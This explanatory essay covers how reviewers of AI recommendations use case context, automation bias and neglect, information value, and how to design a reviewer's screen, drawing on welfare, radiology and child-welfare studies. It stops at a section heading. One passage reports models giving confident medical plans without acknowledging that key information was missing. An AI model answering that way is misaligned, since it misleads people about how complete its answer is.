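# Case context in human review of AI outputs: decision support that informs reviewers and leaves the judgement to them

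## What a reviewer sees and what the model sees

In human review of AI outputs, a person called the reviewer accepts, changes or rejects what an AI system proposes before the proposal affects anyone. Hospitals use human review for diagnoses, welfare offices for claims, and courts for estimates of whether a defendant will reoffend. The AI system is decision support, which means it gives information or a recommendation and the reviewer makes the decision. A recommendation can be a proposed decision, a score or a classification for one case. An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation.

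Organisations add a reviewer because models make mistakes and a person might catch them. To catch them, the reviewer usually needs case context, meaning facts about the particular case that bear on the decision, whether or not the model used them. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a perspective paper on hidden risks in AI systems, uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of human control while weakening actual control. Its examples include reviewers who lack evidence, time, expertise, authority or incentives. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, says in a checklist that the effect of oversight depends largely on its design and on how people carry it out.

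### Three sets of facts

In an invented example, a county pays for home care for people who cannot wash, dress or cook alone, and periodically decides whose care to continue. A model reads old administrative records (past assessments, hours of care billed, earlier claims) and estimates a 70% chance that one claimant no longer needs home care. A caseworker must review that estimate before the county can stop the service. She also has a hospital discharge letter dated last week, which is not among the model's inputs.

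The model used the records. The caseworker can see the letter and whatever part of the records the county's software shows her. Other relevant facts are available to neither the model nor the caseworker. For example, the claimant's daughter may have done the cooking since spring and be about to move away, but nobody has asked about this.

An unobservable is a fact that bears on the outcome but is missing from the model's inputs. The reviewer may well know it. The discharge letter and the daughter's move are both unobservables, but the caseworker has the letter, while nobody at the county knows about the move. A phone call might reveal it.

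If the model is well calibrated, 70% means that of 100 claimants whose records look like this one's, about 70 no longer need care and about 30 still do. The caseworker cannot tell from the figure which group this claimant belongs to, but might be able to tell from the letter. Suppose (these numbers are invented too) that 30% of the claimants who still need care have a recent hospital discharge, compared with 5% of those who do not. That makes 9 of the 30 and 3.5 of the 70, so 9 of the 12.5 claimants with a recent discharge, or 72%, still need care. The chance that this claimant no longer needs care therefore drops from 70% to 28%, even though the model made no mistake with the records it had. This calculation assumes that the two percentages hold among people with records like hers. If the records already reflected the hospital stay, the caseworker would be counting the same fact twice.

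Without the letter, the reviewer has only the records and the 70% score. She can check that the records belong to the right person, that nobody entered an assessment twice, and that the score is not very different from those for near-identical files. These consistency checks are worth making because records do contain errors, but they cannot reveal what the records leave out.

She could also try to make her own forecast from the same records, but that is the kind of task formulas do best. Researchers have known since at least 1954 that even very simple algorithms often predict better than experts. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) asks why anyone would then want the expert. Part of its answer is that people often have information that the algorithm's data do not encode. When they do, there is reason to think that no learning algorithm, however sophisticated,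 can make them redundant. The paper therefore asks whether people's judgement can improve on the best algorithm an organisation could feasibly deploy, rather than whether people beat the algorithm on average.

Some reviewers were given less information than the records contain. In the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, a risk model flagged families as possible fraudsters and a civil servant had to review each one by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the civil servant received no information about why the system had produced a high score. Without that information, the civil servant could not even check for consistency.

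Explaining the score would have solved only part of this problem. Under EDPS guidance, as summarised in Fox Rothschild's *effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), operators should have all the information necessary to understand and evaluate a system's decisions. An account of which records pushed the score up helps the caseworker understand the 70%, but to evaluate it she needs facts from other sources, such as the letter.

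A reviewer also can't count on the output to reveal that information is missing. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) describes a test in which researchers withheld the latter half of a user's last message and checked whether the model would flag the gap or ask a question. In one example, GPT-5.5 produced a detailed three-month plan for mild postpartum depression without acknowledging that key clinical information might be missing. In another, Gemini 3.5 Flash recognised that the message broke off but gave a definitive answer anyway. The examples were hand-picked, GPT-5.5 did the grading, and the paper acknowledges that a clinician might accept the Gemini answer. They show that a model can answer confidently when facts are missing, but not how often this happens.

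### The broken leg

The standard example of a fact that the model lacks comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared clinical with statistical prediction. A statistical model predicts whether a certain person will go to the cinema, and then someone learns that the person has just broken a leg. As *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) retells it, the model's average accuracy no longer matters, because anyone can now predict that the person will stay at home. A "broken leg" is a rare fact that justifies overriding a statistical prediction. In business forecasting, it might be a supply shortage or a planned promotion.

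The discharge letter resembles a broken leg, but a broken leg is conclusive, whereas the letter lowered the estimate from 70% to 28% and left real doubt. A good deal of case context is probably inconclusive in the same way, and a reviewer has to weigh it.

Meehl attached a warning to his example: people see broken legs too often. Almost every file contains something unusual, and a reviewer who is free to override can nearly always find a reason. Suppose that a model is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and that five of its 20 errors involve a true broken leg. A reviewer who overrides those five and nothing else raises the total to 85. A second reviewer overrides the same five and also fifteen more that merely look special. If the model was wrong in three of the fifteen, this reviewer repairs three decisions and spoils twelve, and the total falls to 76, which is worse than having no reviewer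 at all. Overriding pays only in a group of cases where the model is wrong more often than right. (That rule treats both kinds of error as equally costly. In the home-care case they are not, since cutting off someone who cannot cook does more harm than paying for a few unneeded weeks, and this is a fair reason to override more readily in one direction.)

Experiments on how people use such facts have had mixed results. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* reviews some laboratory studies in which people used information from outside the model, but used it suboptimally and gave it no more weight over time. In other studies, forecasters who received "soft" information such as rumours used the correct information well and quickly spotted what was wrong.

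*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues showing that people often blend their own judgement with the algorithm's. This habit may explain errors in both directions, because it leads people to rely on the algorithm too much where their own insight is worth more and too little where it is worth less. Someone who averages the two judgements will give the man with the broken leg a 40% chance of going to the cinema, and will also lower a good prediction because of an irrelevant detail. A reviewer who treats every file as a broken-leg case is showing automation neglect, which means giving an output less weight than it deserves against one's own evidence.

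So the presence of a person is not a safeguard in itself. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) shows this in a formal model where the human agent has private knowledge of the case but may also have biases or motives of their own. In the model, always keeping a human in the loop makes decisions strictly worse for some of the people concerned than having no human at all. This is a theorem about a model, so it can't be used to estimate how many real claimants are in that group, but it does show that adding a reviewer can't be assumed to be harmless.

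### Two errors of automation bias

The opposite failing, automation bias, is giving an automated output more weight than it deserves against other evidence. It produces errors of omission, in which a person fails to notice a problem because the system did not detect it. It also produces errors of commission, in which a person follows a directive from the system without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. The county would make an error of omission if no caseworker opened the file of a claimant whose health had collapsed because the model had raised no concern. It would make an error of commission if the caseworker stopped the care because of the 70%, with the letter on her desk.

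Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, measured both. Eighty undergraduates flew a simulated aircraft, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. Each session contained 100 events. The aid gave no prompt on six of these, and its directive contradicted the gauges or the map on six others. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that their other instruments were always accurate.

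Students with the aid had the correct readings in front of them throughout, but they missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid did not announce. Students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one person followed none.

Asked afterwards how reliable the aid had been, the students guessed about 81%, while the true figure was 94%. They still deferred to it when it was wrong, so overestimating the aid's reliability does not explain this result. This suggests that telling reviewers the system makes mistakes may not cure automation bias.

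Students still did better with the aid, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 without it, because its correct prompts outweighed the errors it caused. These rates should not be applied to a welfare office. The students had ten seconds to react to gauges, while a caseworker may have half an hour and a telephone. But there too, a system can raise average accuracy and still leave people less accurate, on the cases where it fails, than if they had worked alone.

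Skitka gives two possible explanations for errors of commission. People may never look at the other information, or they may look at it and discount it. Putting the letter on the screen should help if caseworkers are not looking at it, but if they are discounting it, they may still follow the number with the letter in full view.

### Four stages of automation

"The system" has so far covered several different jobs. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated them into four stages, and their scheme lets a designer automate each stage to a different degree. Applied to the home-care case, it looks like this:

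| Stage | What software could do for the county |
|---|---|
| Gathering information | Fetch the old records and the discharge letter |
| Analysing it | Put the records in date order, mark where the letter conflicts with them, estimate a probability |
| Choosing an action | Propose that the care should stop |
| Carrying it out | Cancel the service and post the notice |

Supplying case context belongs to the first two stages, and recommending belongs to the third. A county could automate the first two heavily and leave the third entirely to the caseworker, or it could automate only the third and give her a recommendation without any case context.

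Analysis and choice are less separate than the table suggests, because a score works as a recommendation for someone who has to answer yes or no. For example, an estimate of 70% is nominally analysis, but if everyone in the office knows that care normally stops above 60%, it amounts to a proposal to stop care.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, makes a similar distinction in medicine. A laboratory analyser supplies a value for the physician to interpret, whereas current AI systems supply the interpretation, which directly enters the physician's deliberation. Sánchez describes two ways of receiving it. In one, the clinician first works out possible diagnoses, then weighs the system's answer as one piece of evidence among others and looks into any disagreement. In the other, the output anchors the clinician's judgement, and the clinician settles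 disagreements by deferring to the system. Sánchez presents these as the ends of a continuum and does not claim to have observed two types of doctor.

One randomised trial in Sánchez's review shows that access to good output does not by itself produce good decisions. Physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is an old model and the trial used written vignettes, so the size of the gap may not last. The physicians mostly did not benefit from having a better answer than their own available, just as the students in the flight simulator mostly did not use the accurate gauges they had.

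Formally, the human decides in all of these cases. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) asks how far an algorithm can steer such a person through recommendations alone, and the question applies to the county too. Two caseworkers with the same screen may sign the same form after reasoning differently. One reads the letter, works out what it changes, and uses the 70% as evidence about people with similar records. The other sees the 70% first and searches the letter for reasons to agree, so the screen replaces this caseworker's judgement instead of informing it. Anyone who designs such a review has to present the facts, and perhaps the recommendation too, in a way that makes the first approach more likely.

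## Finding out what the reviewer knows that the model does not

The home-care caseworker could improve on the model's 70% because her letter contained information missing from the records. This may not be typical of her office, since few claimants may have such a letter, or most letters may repeat what the billing records already show. The county should find out how often caseworkers have such information before it designs a screen, because reviewers with no additional information will rarely improve on the model.

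Staff first compare the model's inputs with the contents of real files, then interview reviewers about facts that are never recorded in a file. Finally, they test whether reviewers' unaided judgements improve a forecast that already uses the model's output.

### Comparing the inputs with the file

A few dozen closed cases are enough to start with. For each fact that a caseworker could have used, staff write down whether the model receives it and whether something else in the records could stand in for it. For the county, the list might begin like this:

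| Fact | Does the model receive it? | Could the records carry the same news? |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of care billed last quarter | Yes | Yes, it is one of the records |
| Hospital discharge letter | No | Partly, if billing stopped during the hospital stay |
| Daughter who cooks and may move away | No | Partly, if billed hours fell when she started |
| Confusion that a caseworker noticed on the telephone | No | Probably not |

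The last column is important, though easy to skip, because the model's score can already reflect a fact that is missing from its inputs. For example, the inputs may not record a hospital stay, but a two-week gap in billing may already have changed the score in the way the stay would.

Models often lack useful facts for practical reasons. CheXpert, a 2019 system, estimates the probability of various conditions from a chest X-ray alone. A radiologist normally also has the referring doctor's note, the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, explain that such data are much harder to assemble for training than images, because someone has to check the text by hand to protect patients' privacy. Yet the patient's history can change the diagnosis. A cloudy patch on the image could be fluid,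 pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is the most likely explanation, but if the patient has had no persistent cough, cancer becomes more probable.

Free-text notes are a good place to look for missing facts. In *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022) compared investigators' written narratives with their risk ratings on a standard form, the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, in 2,000 child-welfare cases from Washington State. Where the narrative described an unsafe home, the investigator had ticked "no risk" on the form 31.5% of the time. The figure was 27.2% for economic hardship and 22.6% for a lack of basic resources. Investigators also gave ratings that were higher than their narratives suggested. Where the narrative indicated no risk from a child's inability to protect themselves, the investigator had still ticked moderate risk or higher in 45.4%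 of cases.

The same person filled in the form and wrote the notes, so these figures do not measure how accurate the form is. An investigator may tick "high risk" because abuse took place, then explain in the notes that the other parent has since made the child safe. A reviewer who reads the notes sees that explanation, but an algorithm trained on the ratings gets only the tick. The notes aren't always the better source, though, because investigators may have written them late, from a faulty memory, or with different concerns in mind.

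### Asking reviewers

Some facts are in neither the form nor the notes, so staff have to ask for them. Questions about particular cases work better than questions about the job in general. For a recent case in which a caseworker disagreed with the score, the interviewer can ask which fact mattered, how she learned it, and whether she had it before she decided. The last question helps exclude facts she learned only afterwards. The interviewer can also ask whether a colleague would have learned the same thing, because the county cannot count on a fact that came from one lucky telephone call.

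Caseworkers may also know how the model's inputs were collected. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), Saxena and Guha spent two years observing an agency where caseworkers collected information about families and entered it into the algorithms themselves. Caseworkers who have done this can say which fields people fill in carelessly.

Interviews produce a list of candidate cues, but people can be wrong about which cues help them. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) analysed an experiment in which people and a computer-vision model judged whether videos were genuine or deepfakes. Of the seven features analysed, a flickering face offered the most information that people failed to use, although the model used it well. People's judgements reflected whether the video showed someone with dark skin, the feature the model used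 least. Interviews would probably not have revealed either fact.

### Measuring what their judgements add

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, offer a way to measure how much a new piece of information could add to decisions that someone has already made. They call it agent-complementary information value, where the agent can be a person, a model or the two together. It is the difference between two average payoffs:

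$$\mathrm{ACIV}(V; D^b) = R(D^b \cup V) - R(D^b)$$

$D^b$ stands for the existing decisions, such as the model's recommendations. $V$ is the new information, which could be a letter or a reviewer's own judgement. $R$ is the best average payoff anyone could get from the information in the brackets if they knew exactly how it relates to the outcome. So the formula takes the best average payoff achievable with both and subtracts the best achievable with the existing decisions alone.

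Suppose 100 home-care claimants all score 70%, and each correct decision counts for one point. With the score alone, the best policy is to stop care for everyone, which is right 70 times. With the letter, the county can continue care for the 12.5 claimants with a recent discharge, and it is right about the 9 who still need it. It stops care for the other 87.5 and is right 66.5 times. The total is 75.5, so the letter adds 5.5 correct decisions per 100 claimants in this group.

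The answer depends on the payoffs. If the county thinks that wrongly stopping care is three times as bad as wrongly continuing it, then with the score alone it should continue care for everyone with a 70% chance of still needing it. The letter still has some value, but now because claimants without one have only a 24% chance of still needing care, which makes it just worthwhile to stop. A designer who settled the payoffs after the test might therefore have tested the wrong thing.

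A reviewer's judgement can take the place of the letter in the formula. Caseworkers go through a sample of past files and write down the probability that each claimant no longer needs care. They do this without seeing the score, so that it can't influence their judgements. Analysts then fit one statistical model that predicts the outcome from the score alone, and another that predicts it from the score and the caseworker's judgement together. They choose the best decision under each model for cases that weren't used in the fitting, and compare the average payoffs. If the second model does better, the caseworkers know something that the score does not reflect. The exercise also gives the county an unassisted baseline, which shows how well reviewers decide this kind of case without the AI output.

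The sample has to be large enough to make luck an unlikely explanation. In the example, the letter changes about 12 decisions in every 100, roughly 9 for the better and 3 or 4 for the worse, and luck could easily produce that split. With 200 files at that score, the expected split is about 18 improvements to 7 worse decisions. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, a result at least that favourable would occur only about 2% of the time.

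Outcomes are harder to observe. The county may learn that someone ended up in hospital after it stopped their care, but if it continues the care, it may never learn whether they could have managed without it. The decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe, which economists call the selective labels problem. The county could get round this by sending an independent assessor to a random sample of claimants, whatever the caseworker decided. Medical researchers often use a panel of experts instead, which makes the panel's opinion the standard.

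In one demonstration, Guo and colleagues compared radiologists' written reports with five image models. Instead of using a panel, they took the results of two blood tests as the outcome to predict. They found that every model added information to the reports, and vice versa. In the deepfake task, by contrast, people's unaided judgements carried only about 15% of the total available information value, while the AI's predictions carried about 65%. People who saw the AI's predictions reached about 30%, which means that they left much of the information in those predictions unused.

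The measure can also help an organisation choose a model, because the more accurate of two models isn't always more useful to a reviewer who already has most of the information it provides. In an experiment with 421 people who guessed house prices, Guo and colleagues compared two models of almost equal accuracy. One used two features that the researchers had made unintelligible to the participants, so it could add information that the participants couldn't use themselves. It reduced their percentage error by 6.24 points, against 5.96 for the other model. The difference was small, and the researchers had built in the first model's advantage, but the result was in the expected direction.

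Information value has a few limits as a guide to design. It is an upper bound on how much the information can improve decisions, because it assumes that someone uses it perfectly. Even a caseworker who is always wrong can score highly, since an ideal decision-maker would do the opposite of what she recommends. Information value is also an average, so a rare but decisive fact (a "broken leg") barely changes it. A fact that appears in one file out of 100 can add at most one correct decision per 100, however conclusive it is, and a sample of 200 files may contain two examples or none. A low value therefore means that reviewers rarely know better than the model, though they still may in some cases.

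### An experiment with 227 radiologists

The most thorough test of these questions so far is the study by Agarwal and colleagues, first issued in 2023 and revised in August 2026. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. Every radiologist read cases under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with CheXpert's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. Because the researchers varied the predictions and the history independently, they could measure the effect of each.

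Most participants read 60 patient cases once each, 15 under each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. The remaining 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it. Before starting, participants learned how accurate CheXpert was and that it used only the image. They also looked at 50 examples of its output and had to answer comprehension questions correctly.

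For every patient, the radiologists gave a probability that each condition was present. The main results concern two broad findings, clouding in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, all with at least ten years' experience, to read every case with its history. They counted a condition as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%. A radiologist who gave 30% to a condition that the specialists judged absent was therefore off by 0.30.

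The clinical history reduced this deviation by an average of 4.0%. The typical deviation was about 0.22, so this is an improvement of roughly 0.01, which is small but statistically significant. The improvement is direct evidence that radiologists had useful information that the model lacked. CheXpert's predictions produced no significant average improvement, with or without the history.

This happened even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case in which the condition is present than to a random case in which it is absent. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. CheXpert's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's prediction and the radiologist's own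 report reached 0.88, which would beat 86% of them. So the prediction and the report together contained more information than either alone, and the radiologists failed to extract it.

The radiologists took the AI's predictions into account. When they saw them, the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, and they spent about 4% longer on each case. The predictions improved their readings when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and made them worse when it gave an intermediate one. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own reading, but harmed the readings of those who were already confident that the condition was absent. These effects cancelled out on average. Paying some of the radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference.

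The study measures accuracy against expert consensus, and the AI's ranking depends on which experts are chosen. When the researchers replaced the Mount Sinai panel with the average opinion of the other participants, CheXpert fell from the 78th percentile to between the 43rd and 48th. The pattern of where its help improved or harmed readings held under both standards. CheXpert is also an old image classifier, and a newer system that also read the clinical history would leave the radiologist with less information that the AI lacks. The study is better evidence about how people combine two sources of information than about how well today's AI reads X-rays.

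### Counting the same fact twice

Working through the discharge letter again in odds helps explain why the radiologists lost the benefit. A 70% chance that the need for care has ended means odds of 7 to 3. The letter is six times as likely if the need continues (30% against 5%), so the caseworker divides the odds by six. That gives odds of 7 to 18, or 28%, as before.

The factor of six is correct only if the score does not already reflect any of the information in the letter. Suppose the model's records include hospital bills. The model will already have lowered the scores of claimants with a recent stay, so those who still score 70% must have other strong signs of recovery. Among people with that score, a recent discharge might be only twice as common in those who still need care as in those who do not. If the records contain all the information in the letter, a recent discharge will be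 equally common in both groups, and the letter adds nothing.

| How much of the letter's news the records already carry | Factor that remains | Odds that the need has ended | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 7 to 18 | 28% |
| Part | 2 | 7 to 6 | 54% |
| All | 1 | 7 to 3 | 70% |

A caseworker who divides the odds by six in every case commits signal dependence neglect. She treats the model's output and her own view as separate evidence when both rest partly on the same facts. If the right answer is 70%, she will arrive at 28% and feel that she has been careful because she read the letter. She cannot tell from the letter which factor applies, but the county can work it out by taking past claimants who scored about 70% and comparing what percentage of each outcome group had a recent discharge. Using the percentages from all claimants would give the wrong factor.

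Agarwal and colleagues used the same arithmetic to describe their radiologists, only starting from the person's own view and adding the AI's. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds into addition:

$$\log\frac{p(\omega=1\mid A,H)}{p(\omega=0\mid A,H)} = b\,\log\frac{\pi(A\mid \omega=1,\tilde{s})}{\pi(A\mid \omega=0,\tilde{s})} + d\,\log\frac{\pi(\omega=1\mid H)}{\pi(\omega=0\mid H)}$$

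Here $\omega=1$ means the condition is present, $A$ is the AI's prediction, and $H$ is all the other information the radiologist has. The left side is the radiologist's belief after seeing both. On the right, the term multiplied by $d$ is the radiologist's own view, and the term multiplied by $b$ is the evidence from the AI. The radiologist takes $\tilde{s}$ into account when judging how much new information the AI's prediction contains. A radiologist who combines the two perfectly has $b=d=1$ and $\tilde{s}=H$, so the AI counts only for what it adds. Automation bias means $b>d$, and automation neglect means $b<d$. With signal dependence neglect, $\tilde{s}$ is empty, and the radiologist treats the AI's prediction as if it were based on different evidence from their own.

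The best-fitting version had an empty $\tilde{s}$, with a weight of 0.26 on the AI and 0.88 on the radiologist's own view. At a weight of 0.26, AI evidence that should have multiplied the odds by six multiplied them by only about 1.6. The radiologists therefore gave the AI's evidence too little weight and also misjudged what it was evidence of.

Giving the AI too little weight can't explain the harm on its own, because someone who moves too cautiously in the right direction ends up no further from the best answer than before. Signal dependence neglect can move a person in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow on an image and puts the chance of disease at 60%, while the AI gives 30%. Her estimate should fall, because the AI's prediction is lower even though it is based on the same image, shadow included. But only about 15% of patients have the condition, so 30% seems to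 be evidence of disease when she considers it by itself. With the weights from the study, her estimate rises to about 64%. Similarly, when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists in the study raised their probability on average, although the best use of the two sources would have lowered it.

The researchers also grouped the readings by what the theory predicted. In 22.5% of them, treating the AI as independent pointed in the opposite direction from the correct calculation, and the AI's help increased the deviation by 0.042. In 25.1%, treating it as independent pointed in the right direction without going too far, and the AI's help reduced the deviation by 0.095. In the rest, the theory made no firm prediction, and the deviation increased by 0.032. These results support the explanation fairly strongly, although the researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis.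 It also assumes that the probabilities a radiologist reports for the various conditions capture all the information he or she has in common with the AI.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out the consequences in theory. In their model, a person and an AI draw on a common pool of sources, and the overlap is the share of the AI's information that the person's information makes redundant. People neglect this overlap. When it is small, they benefit from even a weak AI. When it is moderate, a weak AI makes their decisions worse and only a strong one improves them. When it is large, assistance is never best, and either the person or the AI should decide alone. Under the model's assumptions, the overlap stays about the same as the AI improves, as long as the AI keeps drawing on the same pool of sources. A county that measured the overlap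 once might be able to rely on the result through several updates of the AI, but not after someone connected the AI to the hospital's records.

### Deciding who takes which case

If people combine the two sources badly, the obvious alternative is to divide the cases between them. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best division for clouding in the lungs, using the AI's prediction to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who saw the prediction. They weighed diagnostic errors against the cost of the radiologist's time, which they put at $10 per patient.

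When a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should handle almost everything. As that cost rises, radiologists should take more cases, up to 51%, and decide most of those without the AI's prediction. The division with the fewest errors led to better decisions than unassisted radiologists made and saved about $4.90 of their time per patient. If radiologists combined evidence perfectly, a large share of cases would instead go to radiologists with the AI's help. Even at a cost of $10,000 per missed diagnosis, though, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, because the radiologist would never change the decision in those cases.

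The calculation treats one condition at a time and assumes that radiologists would behave as they did in the experiment. A radiologist who knows that she sees only doubtful cases may start reading them differently. The researchers leave open whether the result carries over to generative AI. A county that has promised a human decision on every claim can't leave any of them to the model. It can still learn from the study that reviewers are most valuable where the model is uncertain, and that showing them its prediction in those cases may do harm. The best arrangement also depends on how badly people combine evidence, which training might change.

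### Call screening in Allegheny County

In a laboratory, researchers can easily separate the reviewer's information from the model's. This is harder in working offices, as studies of child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, show. Workers there answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to "screen in" a call, which means sending someone to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses administrative records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. The worker also hears the call, which the tool does not use.

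The county later discovered that a fault had fed wrong values into the score, mostly zeros where the records contained something else. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what the scores should have been and examined how workers responded to the wrong ones. Their data cover 11,802 calls between January 2015 and December 2017, so they describe the tool's first year and a half in use.

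The workers followed the tool to some extent, but not blindly. After it was introduced, they screened in 71% of the calls that belonged in the highest risk group, compared with 58% before. Among calls that displayed a score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and about 30% of the others. They screened in 57% of the calls that the tool wrongly labelled as mandatory investigations, compared with 66% of all calls with that label, even though turning one down required a supervisor's approval. Below the highest risk group, they were much less successful at spotting scores that were too high.

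The later investigations suggest that the workers had good reasons. Among screened-in calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, but for only 15% of the rest. This check isn't fully independent, because the investigator's decision is another human judgement and nobody investigated the calls that workers had turned down.

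It is less clear what kind of knowledge the workers had. They could hear the caller, which gave them information from outside the model. But they could also open the administrative system and read the correct version of the records that the tool had misread. In that case they had a correct copy of the model's inputs rather than information it was never given. Both are good reasons to give reviewers the underlying records, but only the first would still apply once the county had repaired the fault. The episode also shows that a list of inputs describes only what a model is supposed to receive, so staff who compare inputs with files should look at the values that the live system actually used.

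De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that these workers had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score may be less able to notice a wrong one.

Saxena and Guha summarise two 2022 studies of the same office. Cheng and colleagues found that the tool's own decisions would have been racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding mistaken recommendations. Kawakami and colleagues found that the screeners had received very little information about how the tool worked and considered it unreliable because it behaved in unexpected ways. The screeners had turned learning about it into a shared guessing game. These workers were evidently adding something, but to avoid counting a fact twice they needed to know how much of it the score already contained, and they had to guess.

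### Judgement that adds noise or bias

The screeners in Allegheny County may not be typical, since discretion can also make decisions less fair. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study by Albright (2019) of bail decisions in Kentucky, where the racial gap in detention grew after judges began to receive risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. If those overrides rested on real facts about the defendants, they should predict who later failed to appear in court or committed a new offence. The difference in override rates alone can't show whether they do, but it is a good reason to run the test separately for each group.

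De-Arteaga and colleagues also mention earlier work on Maryland sentencing, in which judges received recommendations that contained human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but were more likely to follow those that were mistakenly lenient towards violent offenders. An overall figure for how often reviewers catch errors would not show this difference.

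Bias can also reach the model before the reviewer sees anything. In the Washington State data, one of the best predictors of the overall risk rating was the caseworker's rating of how far the parents had cooperated with the agency. Saxena and colleagues found that caseworkers who rated a parent as uncooperative also tended to give low ratings for parenting skills and for warmth towards the child. Some of these ratings may be accurate, but some may reflect a bad first meeting. A model trained on them builds the caseworker's opinion into its score. If the next reviewer reads the old notes and forms the same opinion, her agreement with the score looks like confirmation, even though both are based on the caseworker's impression.

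Reviewers also differ a great deal. In the radiology experiment, 48% of participants did better with the AI's help, and neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. A test that pools everyone may therefore find useful knowledge that only a few people have. If the county has enough cases per person, it can check each caseworker's judgements separately; otherwise, it can at least check whether the pooled result depends on two or three caseworkers. It should also look at the decisions reviewers make, since someone can know a useful fact and still override the model badly.

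If the discharge letter adds a lot in many cases, the county may do best to make hospital discharges an input to the model, which can learn how much of that information is already in its other records. Caseworkers would then concentrate on facts too rare or varied to code, such as the daughter's upcoming move. If the caseworkers' judgements add nothing, that may be because they have seen only the same records as the model. Before giving up on review, the county could repeat the test with caseworkers who telephone the claimant first.

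## Putting the case file in front of the reviewer

A claimant's file may hold hundreds of pages from several offices, and one sentence in a hospital letter may settle the case. The caseworker can use that sentence only if she finds it before she decides, so someone at the county has to choose which facts go on her screen and how to label them.

### Starting from the rule

Under the county's rule, care continues if the claimant cannot wash, dress or cook alone. A designer can split the rule into three questions and look for the most recent evidence on each. In medicine, the same approach would show a patient's cough to a doctor who has to tell pneumonia from cancer, even though both can cause a cough.

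A designer who starts from the database instead will probably show whatever is easiest to fetch. For the county, that would be billed hours and payment codes. Billed hours measure how much help the county paid for, which is only indirect evidence of what the claimant can do.

The exact wording of the rule also determines which decision a fact supports. Suppose the claimant's daughter cooks for her every evening. The claimant eats well but still can't cook alone, so her care should continue. If the rule depended on whether anyone was already meeting her needs, the same fact would be a reason to stop her care.

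Some facts in the file should stay off the main screen. An old note that the claimant was "uncooperative" doesn't help answer any of the three questions, and it could affect how the caseworker reads everything else. She can still find the note in the full file if she has a reason to look for it.

### Sources, dates and gaps

"Cannot stand long enough to cook (ward nurse, 5 October)" is much easier for a caseworker to weigh than "Cannot cook", because it shows who observed the problem and how recently. The date should be the day someone observed the fact. If an assessor visited in August and a clerk copied the result into a new form in March, a screen that shows only the March date makes the finding look seven months more recent than it is.

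Sources also help to expose copies. A file may have three entries recording that the claimant can dress herself, two of which staff copied from the first. If the software can trace all three to one home visit, it should show them as one entry so that the caseworker doesn't count a single observation three times.

An empty field can mean that the answer is no, that nobody asked, or that the software failed to fetch the answer. The last of these happened in Allegheny County's screening tool, which produced zeros that looked like answers. The reviewer's screen therefore needs labels such as "nobody has asked" and "records unavailable".

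Facts that may be out of date also need a label. A fixed age limit is simple but crude, because a date of birth never changes, while an assessment of someone's walking can be wrong the day after a fall. The county could instead tie the label to events. After a hospital stay, for example, the software would label every earlier assessment of washing, dressing and cooking.

When two entries conflict, the software should show both. The newer one may be a copying error, or the two may describe different things. If the program silently keeps the newer entry, the reviewer won't know there is a conflict to resolve.

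Each entry should link to the original record and open it at the relevant passage. A caseworker who has to log in to another system and search a 40-page scan will often not check the original.

### The home-care screen, item by item

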